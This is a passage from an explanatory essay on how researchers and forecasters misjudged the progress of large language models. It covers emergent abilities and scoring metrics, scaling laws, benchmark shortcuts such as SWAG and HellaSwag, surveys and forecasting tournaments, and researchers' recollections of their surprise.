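| Doing better at maths problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions on 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
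| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 3 × 10²⁴ |

The last row shows how easily people could misread a failure. GPT-3 had scored 49% on that test, no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that it might have failed because it reads only from left to right, and they proposed building a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM then beat chance without that change, at three times GPT-3's size and with about eight times the computation.

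Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many people read this as evidence against forecasting altogether.

Some of the suddenness may come from how few model sizes were tested. Each version of GPT-3 up to 13 billion parameters was less than three times the size of the one before, but the next, at 175 billion, was more than thirteen times the size. Arithmetic improved most between those last two versions, and with no sizes tested in between, a gradual improvement would look like a jump.

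### Harsh scoring

In May 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues offered a broader explanation in a paper that asked whether emergent abilities were a mirage. Their abstract, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), attributes the apparent abilities to "the researcher's choice of metric" rather than a fundamental change in the models. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right independently with probability *p*, and the grader accepts only perfect answers, the expected score is *p*⁵.

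| Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 100% | 100% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays close to zero and then rises sharply, although nothing sudden has happened to the model. A pass mark makes the jump even sharper. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example in which a skill grows slowly with the logarithm of a model's size, but the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 when the skill crosses the threshold.

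Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility a year earlier and tested it on six tasks. Among small models, the larger ones gave the right answers more probability, even though their scores stayed at chance. But the researchers thought this explained only part of the pattern, because scores also rose suddenly on multiple-choice questions, where the model picks one option and doesn't have to get a string of digits right. The improving probabilities also did not show at what size scores would start to rise.

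Du and colleagues checked the multiple-choice case in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On two sets of exam questions, they replaced right-or-wrong marking with two finer measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. On all three measures, the models started to improve only after their pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.

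The clearest evidence of real jumps comes from much smaller models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied copies of models with 14 to 410 million parameters, saved at different points in training. Each size had ten versions with different random starting numbers. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once in the prompt. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. All-or-nothing scoring can't have created that jump, because a probability can take any value from 0 to 1.

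The timing of the jump was partly luck. Some versions of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten versions at each of 160 and 410 million parameters did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The jump coincided with one part of the network beginning to attend to the previous token, and another to the place where the sequence had appeared before. When Baherwani and colleagues put the new attention patterns into the model saved just before the jump, it could do most of what the later model could.

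The experiment suggests how a model's loss can fall smoothly while its abilities appear suddenly. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each abruptly but at a different moment, the average will look smooth. But repeating a sequence is much simpler than writing an essay, and the jumps in this experiment happen during one model's training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes.

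As of November 2026, the dispute has narrowed but not ended. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, accepts that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps, but it also cites several studies that found sharp changes in continuous measures, so scoring can't explain all of them. Researchers still don't know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. Part of the dispute is over the word "emergent", which some researchers use for any ability that nobody trained a model to have, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out.

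Forecasting remains difficult whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually. If performance changes sharply at some model size, results from smaller models may not reveal the change in advance, and *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives this as one reason why extrapolation fails. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes the reliable prediction of task scores as a challenge. A forecaster in 2018 could have noticed some abilities coming by tracking the probability that models gave to correct answers, but only by choosing the right tasks and the right measure in advance, when most people were judging whole answers and whole pages.

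### Who expected it, and on what evidence

The idea that predicting text might lead to intelligence is much older than GPT-2. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, because a word to which it assigns probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store. A word with a probability of one in eight takes three bits, while one with a probability of one in two takes one bit. In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter founded a prize for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, arguing that a program would need knowledge and intelligence to do it very well.

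Hutter's argument about prediction has held up better than his contest has as a guide to method. The contest rewarded clever, compact programs, because its rules limit computing time and memory and count the size of the decompression program against the entrant. OpenAI succeeded with GPT-3, which takes up hundreds of gigabytes and so could never win a prize for shrinking 100 megabytes.

In a 2011 paper that Gwern quotes, Collobert and colleagues came closer to what OpenAI later did. They noted that people predicted English text about 0.2 bits per character better than simple n-gram models did, and asked whether a program could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" by closing that gap. They did not say how large such a program would have to be or when anyone might build it.

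In December 2017, fourteen months before GPT-2, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They tested translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, and found that errors followed a power law in all four. The paper was public and gave a solid reason to expect that more text and larger models would keep improving predictions, though not to expect essays or conversation in particular. Hestness and colleagues found that text should grow faster than the model. Later, Kaplan and colleagues found that it should grow more slowly, and Hoffmann and colleagues found a balance in between.

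Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI was the most confident in public. In summer 2019, after GPT-2 and almost a year before GPT-3, he said, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things," as quoted in Gwern's essay. His prediction named no task or date, so nobody could have shown it to be wrong.

OpenAI's spending is better evidence of what its leaders believed. By Gwern's account, it lacked the kind of funding that its rival DeepMind got from Google, and it set up a for-profit company partly to raise enough money to build larger models. He puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million. DeepMind and Google had more computing power and could have built something similar. He thinks they held back because they did not believe that size was enough, though this is an outsider's reading of their motives.

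The most precise forecast was the power law that Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. They wrote that larger models would continue to perform better. The same month, Google's researchers showed that people rated their chatbot Meena more highly as its predictions improved. These two results were the best public evidence for scaling before GPT-3. The power-law paper was not entirely independent of GPT-3, because several of its authors worked on both and may have known of the plans.

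Even Kaplan and colleagues seem to have underestimated how soon models would approach the limit of their formulas. They calculated that the formulas had to break down by about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation, and warned that this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second.) They described that point as "many orders of magnitude away", but training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

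### Forecasts and recollections

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* is a reaction to GPT-3, though he often gets credit for predicting all this. He wrote that the lack of diminishing returns surprised most people, "including myself". He had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters, but had thought that returns were starting to shrink with recent models such as Meena and Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. He also wrote that he had been highly sceptical of scaling's advocates when he became interested in AI in 2004. He asked whether anyone had predicted, in numbers, that this would happen where it did, and answered, "Not that I know of."

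He deserves credit for seeing what GPT-3 implied while it was new, when many researchers found it dull. His essay also names several people who had believed in scaling much earlier, among them Sutskever and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1998 Moravec forecast that computers powerful enough to rival a human would become affordable in the 2020s. His forecast gave a date, but it was about hardware, not language. Lists like this also leave out people who were just as sure of ideas that failed, so they can't show how often such confidence turns out to be right.

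Sutskever later recalled that the ideas had all existed, but that data, computing power and the conviction to combine them had been missing. He may remember OpenAI's thinking accurately, but he gave this explanation after the models had succeeded. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years after GPT-3, Gwern describes how quickly such memories can form. He writes that people first called the GPT-3 paper disappointing. Within six months, by his account, researchers were saying they had predicted the result all along, and by 2022 it was too obvious to be interesting.

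Gwern had taken a side, and his sketch was not a survey. But the poll of language researchers from the same spring somewhat supports his suspicion, since few of them thought that scaling could solve nearly all of their field's problems. He has also left his own mistakes in the text, including a 2022 prediction that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out that November, and rival companies hurried to release their own chatbots. He later added a note calling this his most important wrong prediction.

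## Who was surprised, and which assumptions misled them

Gwern could correct himself because he still had a written record of his wrong prediction. Most people who now say whether language models surprised them left no such record, and people tend to remember their past expectations as closer to what actually happened. The strongest evidence of surprise is a written expectation that proved wrong and that its author later gave up. An admission of surprise without an earlier written expectation is weaker evidence, and an account given years later is weaker still.

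By that standard, two of the researchers who devised the Winograd schemas come first, because they admitted in print that their published prediction had failed. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is close behind. He wrote in 2021 that he had expected a set of competition mathematics problems to stay hard for machines in the near future, and that a program solving more than half of them would impress him. Google's Minerva did so in June 2022. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt counts himself among the experts who had underestimated progress.

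### Hofstadter and Pinker

Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind is unusually easy to follow because he kept writing about machines and language. In 2011 he had warned that the Winograd challenge would bring clever tricks and no understanding. In early 2018 he criticized Google Translate as shallow in an essay in the Atlantic. One of his test passages described a couple who own two of everything, including his car and her car, and his towels and her towels. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program produced *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which lost the distinction between his and hers. In a Q&A with Quartz, he said that producing a translation as beautiful as the original was "way out of the domain of Google Translate".

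Hofstadter had changed his view somewhat by the time he tried GPT-3. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay for the Economist, he wrote that he had never expected to see such achievements in his lifetime, but he still thought the fluent prose had nothing behind it. When he and a colleague asked GPT-3 when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it gave a date in October 2017. It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. He called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because the program had no idea that it had no idea. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to that because his record as a forecaster wasn't impressive.

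In a podcast interview in June 2023, after GPT-4, Douglas Hofstadter said that he had once expected machines to need hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind, and that the speed of progress had "completely caught me off guard". He was now torn between expecting machines to eclipse people in five years and expecting it in twenty. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes part of the interview.

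The "hundreds of years" figure is his memory of what he believed early in his career, so nobody can check it. His doubts also began well before ChatGPT. He named the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov as one of the early shocks, and the post that transcribes the interview reports that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. If so, he was already worried while he was being scathing in public. Written statements are better evidence of past beliefs than memories are, but they can overstate how sure a person was.

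In a 2022 letter, Steven Pinker doubted that each larger model would avoid the last one's blunders, but he conceded in passing that large networks had refuted his own intuitions about what they could do. There is little reason to doubt this concession, because he made it before ChatGPT and it went against his general argument. He didn't say what his intuitions had been, so it is impossible to tell how far off they were.

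### Researchers looking back

Quanta Magazine's interviews, published in 2025, contain the fullest first-hand accounts. Hindsight distorts this kind of evidence most, though a second person supports some of the accounts. Ray Mooney remembers finding the transformer paper interesting but not a breakthrough. Nazneen Rajani, then his student, separately remembers his reaction in the reading group as more or less "Meh", while she and others thought the paper could be a turning point.

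Christopher Potts, who chairs the linguistics department at Stanford, expected GPT-3 to be a party trick. When someone in his group got early access, he planned to expose it by asking logic questions that it could not have memorised. After several tries, he had to tell the group that it was much more than a party trick. His story is better evidence than most of the others because he made his prediction before he tested the model.

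Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania gave GPT-3 the problems from his recent doctoral students' dissertations. He thought he could now reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and he describes the experience as a career crisis. ChatGPT shook him less two years later, although he hadn't predicted it and doubts that anyone had. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, estimated that GPT-2's common sense was near zero and GPT-3's was "about two-thirds good".

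Tal Linzen of New York University said that even five years earlier, he would never have thought that people could type an instruction into a language model and have it continue the text by doing what they asked. Few forecasts had covered this possibility. The researchers who answered the 2016 survey gave separate dates for essays, translation and question answering, so a respondent could have dated each correctly without imagining that people would use one text box for all of them.

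Sam Bowman was less surprised than most. He often had to check the scores that teams submitted to a leaderboard of language tests, and he noticed that more and more of the high scores came from old or simple ideas applied on a larger scale. He now works at Anthropic, which sells language models, so he isn't a neutral witness, but few people in universities could follow the results as closely as they came in.

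Some researchers deny that there was much to be surprised about. Anna Rogers, of the IT University of Copenhagen, doesn't think that anyone has solved language. She also sees no new principle in the GPT models, because researchers had been training programs on large amounts of text since about 2013 in the hope that this would help with other tasks. Emily Bender calls the move to chatbots a dead end. Both disagree with their colleagues about how much ChatGPT achieved, but neither says that she foresaw it.

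Others say that the success of scaling was obvious. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023 for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). Some described making models larger as a reliable recipe that was easy to follow if you had the hardware. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during those months, so the interviews show what seemed obvious by then. A minority disagreed. One pointed out that earlier attempts to scale up had brought diminishing returns, and another that people underestimate the engineering work needed to train a large model.

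### What researchers believed in 2022

The spring 2022 poll of language researchers avoids this problem, because Michael and colleagues collected the answers before ChatGPT existed. They also asked each person to guess, in bands of 20 percentage points, how many others would agree with each statement. On average, people guessed that 47% would agree that scaling could solve practically any important problem in the field. In fact 17% agreed, and this was the largest gap in the survey.

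Respondents underestimated support for the three rival views by 12 to 19 points. Half thought linguistic structure was necessary, and about half thought some important problems would require strong assumptions designed by experts and built into the program. Sixty-one percent expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to draw clearly on the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. That figure especially surprised Michael and colleagues, because the most-cited systems of 2022 owed so little to either field.

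Among the survey's respondents, sceptics of scaling outnumbered believers by almost five to one but thought that the field was evenly split. The believers were probably just more vocal. Three-quarters of the respondents used Twitter for research, and Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at Pennsylvania, said that was where people went to read the pro-scaling side. Dugan read the survey at his first conference, a few months before ChatGPT came out. He thought that people with such opinions sounded like "nutcases" and dismissed the group that expected scaling to lead to general intelligence.

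The 327 respondents were only about 5% of the researchers who qualified. Americans were overrepresented and Chinese researchers underrepresented, and almost three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities. Researchers in companies may well have had a higher opinion of scaling. On a related question, 58% of them said that private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 82% of academics.

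### Tasks that seem to need common sense

Levesque and his co-authors assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve pronouns because people do, and Hofstadter reasoned about translation in much the same way. The blog post *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (February 2018) pointed out that Google Translate already produced mediocre translations without any human experience of the world, so excellent translation might not need it either. This argument shows only that Hofstadter could be wrong, since a method that produces mediocre translations may never produce excellent ones. But Hofstadter's own essay on GPT-3 lists the translation of complex, highly idiomatic passages among the things that networks could now do.

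Such an assumption can fail because the machine finds a shortcut. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found one in their earlier test, SWAG. Each question gave a video caption, such as one about a woman sitting down at a piano, and four possible next events. People scored 88%. The best programs of 2018 scored less than 60% until BERT reached 86%. When Zellers and colleagues hid the caption and showed BERT only the four endings, it still scored 75%. When they also shuffled the words of each ending, it scored 60%, compared with 25% for guessing. A weak language model had written the wrong endings, and BERT had mostly learned to recognise that model's style.

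They built HellaSwag to close this loophole. The first GPT model wrote the new wrong endings, and the researchers kept the ones that BERT could not tell from real text. One of these endings was that a driver should stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. People got 95.6% of the new questions right, while the larger version of BERT got 47.3%, even after training on tens of thousands of similar questions.

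The assumption can also fail because the machine learns some of the knowledge from text. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag with ten worked examples in its prompt. It scored 98.0% on the half of the test drawn from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, where people scored 96.5%, and 90.1% on the half drawn from video captions, where people scored 94.0%. The right answers in the WikiHow half are the next sentences of articles on the web, so GPT-4 may have been trained on many of them. It is less likely to have been trained on the captions, but it still scored 38 points higher than BERT on that half.

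Hofstadter held a version of this assumption about network architecture. In 2023 he said he would never have believed that deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction, since the brain is full of loops. Readers of the transcript replied that language models do have a loop, because each new token joins the text that the model reads to produce the next one. A model can therefore build on what it has already written, much as a person works through a problem on paper. No one yet knows how much this loop matters compared with the loops in a brain.

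### Extrapolating from the models of 2019

Zellers and colleagues also estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match people on HellaSwag. They converted the training of several existing models into hours on one fast graphics card of the time, plotted each model's score against the logarithm of its hours, and fitted a straight line. They extended the line to the human score and got 10⁹ hours, or more than 100,000 years. They called this a rough estimate and said it assumed no improvement in algorithms or hardware.

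| Date | System | HellaSwag score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT, larger version | 47.3% |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 85.2% |
| March 2020 | ALUM (Microsoft) | 85.6% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 95.3% |
| – | People | 95.6% |

RoBERTa closed more than three-quarters of the gap in two months. This doesn't strictly contradict the estimate, because RoBERTa was BERT with better training, and Zellers and colleagues had excluded that kind of improvement. But anyone who had used the estimate to judge how long the test would stay hard for models would have been badly wrong.

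The estimate was fragile because it depended heavily on the slope of the line. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points. If, to use invented figures, it adds 10 points, covering the 48 points between BERT and people would take 10^4.8, or about 60,000, times as much computing. If it adds 20 points, covering the same gap would take 10^2.4, or about 250, times as much. A handful of models that differed in design and training text was too little evidence to estimate the slope precisely enough.

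A billion hours is also less hopeless than it sounds. A company with 100,000 such cards would finish in about fourteen months. If each card did 10¹³ operations a second without pause, the total would be 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That was far out of reach for a university in 2019, but it was only about a hundred times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 a year later.

Two years later, Hendrycks, Burns, Steinhardt and colleagues (2021) reasoned in the same way about 12,500 competition problems in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. They acknowledged that scaling was solving most other text-based tasks, but even enormous transformers did badly on MATH. They concluded that relying on larger budgets and models would be impractical "if scaling trends continue", and that progress would probably require new algorithms.

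Minerva scored 50.3% fifteen months after Hendrycks and colleagues published their paper. The result supports part of what they wrote, because Google did not rely on size alone. Minerva was also trained further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, and it worked through each problem in steps. The trend the paper had measured did not continue, but ending it took much less than a reader of the paper would have expected.

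### New ideas about language

Many researchers thought better language programs would need better theories of language. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University remembers a Google workshop in New York at which Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the inventors of the transformer, stressed how little insight about language had gone into the design. He listed one arbitrary decision after another, almost as a provocation, and then showed how well the result worked. Pavlick says most of the academics went home thinking the transformer was "all just hacks".

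In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton took the opposite view. He argued that general methods that rely on computing power eventually outperform methods that build in expert knowledge. Three years later, Michael and colleagues put a strong version of this claim to language researchers in their scaling question, and only 17% agreed.

The GPT models support Sutton's view on linguistics, since they became fluent with no built-in grammar or dictionary. But they also needed new ideas about networks and training. LSTMs did worse than transformers on the later parts of a passage, and ChatGPT depended on training models on human rankings. Someone who said in 2016 that the networks of the day would never write a good essay at any affordable size may therefore have been right, even if their reasoning was wrong.

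The 2022 survey's more cautious claim, that *some* important problems will require linguistic structure, is hard to refute because a single such problem would make it true. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India describes one that might come close. After ChatGPT appeared, many people in India planned to have the models work in English and put a translation program between the model and the user. A maths question about sharing a key lime pie would then be translated into Hindi for readers who mostly don't know what a key lime pie is. The example shows that work remained after models became fluent in English, but it is about culture more than grammar, and a better model might learn to replace the pie with something familiar without a linguist's help.

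### Work by outsiders

Bowman recalls that the people who did the early work on scaling mostly worked at companies and had never had close ties to academic language researchers, who saw them as outsiders. The two groups hardly talked, and their ideas of what was happening came to differ. For a while, he says, academics disapproved of papers that were mainly about GPT-3.

Researchers who stopped looking at GPT-3 had some good reasons. OpenAI had not released the model, access cost money, and nobody outside the company could repeat the training or inspect the text it was trained on. Rogers considered creating another test for it but decided there was no point, because finding out what a company's product can do was "product testing for free". That is a fair argument about how a scientist should spend her time, but it has no bearing on whether the product will work. Researchers who stopped looking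 at GPT-3 for this reason lost the best evidence of what was coming.

Status also played a part. Gururaja and colleagues describe a cycle in which a new method appears, many people apply it to every available task, and then others look for its flaws or for something better. Their interviewees mostly regarded the second stage as low-status work. One preferred to leave "pushing numbers" to graduate students, and several put scaling in the same category. Michael, who later led the survey, remembers thinking that scaling up to beat each new test was not inherently interesting. Researchers who choose projects for their interest will tend to learn late when a boring method succeeds.

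Still, 82% of respondents to the 2022 survey expected the most-cited research of the next ten years to come from industry, even though most of them doubted the companies' method.

Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI says a lot of the problems people were working on disappeared in a day when ChatGPT came out. At a major language conference about a week later, he heard someone ask whether it would be the last one. At Princeton, a student handed Christiane Fellbaum a paper with Fellbaum's name on it and asked her about it. She leafed through it and thought it looked like her work before learning that ChatGPT had written it.

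### Forecasters who knew about scaling

Unlike the researchers of 2016, people who made forecasts in 2021 had seen GPT-3 and could draw on the power law for loss, which had been public for over a year. That summer Steinhardt paid for forecasts from Hypermind, a platform where people compete for prizes, on four tests of machine learning. Two of them, MATH and MMLU (the exam questions on 57 subjects), mostly measure what language models can do. The other two are about video and images.

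| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | – | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the program | – | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results also fell above the ranges that the forecasters had thought 90% likely to contain them. The forecasters had expected scores on MATH to pass 50% in 2025. Image results fell short of their forecast, so they were not too cautious about everything.

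Hypermind's forecasters had weak incentives, since the prize for each question came to about $20 per person, and the website limited how wide a range they could enter. Neither problem applied to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record that Steinhardt paid separately to predict the MATH score in 2026. Its members put the chance of a score above 50% by then at only about one in four. Minerva scored above 50% in 2022, four years earlier than the forecast date.

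Knowing about scaling was of limited help because the power law gives a model's average loss, and nobody could convert that into a MATH score. The forecasters had only a few earlier attempts to go on, all using GPT-2 and GPT-3. When Hendrycks and colleagues had models write out their steps before answering, scores fell. When so few people have worked on a task, a single better attempt can change the score a great deal, so a sensible forecast has to cover a very wide range.

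Some forecasters did better the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH score, 69.6%, was a little below the middle of his range, and the MMLU score was somewhat above the middle of his range for that test. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than him. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median that July was 72.5%, though Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing models would already have scored 74.2%. One participant suspected that the website lowered people's forecasts by showing the current score next to the question. If so, the forecasters stayed too close to the present, like people who always put a task the same number of years away.

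A separate tournament in 2022 compared AI experts with superforecasters, generalists with very good records on other subjects. In the first round, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. Minerva scored within five points of that before many of them had finished. The experts did better, possibly because more of them had heard about Minerva in time. Keeping up with the latest results seems to have mattered more than general forecasting skill or knowing that models tend to improve as they get larger.

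Steinhardt is hopeful about experts because the ones he thought had done badly in 2021 had only given him opinions in the hallway, while those who did well the next year had written down numbers for a small reward. Two results are weak evidence, however. He also realized that his reasoning about MATH had accounted for larger models but not for the additional text they are usually trained on.

### Whether money explains the surprise

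A more charitable explanation is that the researchers may have understood language models well enough but could not have known how much companies would spend on them. Any forecast that gives a date depends on a guess about budgets. Someone who expected fluent essays to require a hundred thousand years of computing, and expected nobody to pay for it, was wrong only about the spending.

The 2022 survey is an imperfect test of whether money was the main thing limiting respondents' expectations. Michael and colleagues told them to assume any computing power and data that could exist this century, and 83% still did not believe that existing techniques would be enough. If money had been the main limit, more of them should have believed it under that assumption. The test is imperfect because the statement they were judging was so sweeping.

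Some predictions mentioned no budget and were about what a program could learn at any cost, so higher spending does not excuse them. Levesque and his co-authors wrote that a large body of text would probably not help much, and Bender and Koller thought that no program trained only to predict text could do simple sums. On the MATH benchmark, much of the progress that forecasters failed to predict came from better training text and written-out steps, and people in the field already knew that budgets were growing.

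Spending probably explains part of the error in the dates forecast in 2016, when even OpenAI was still a small laboratory. It explains Potts's surprise less well, because GPT-3 was already paid for and available to him when he expected it to fail his logic questions.
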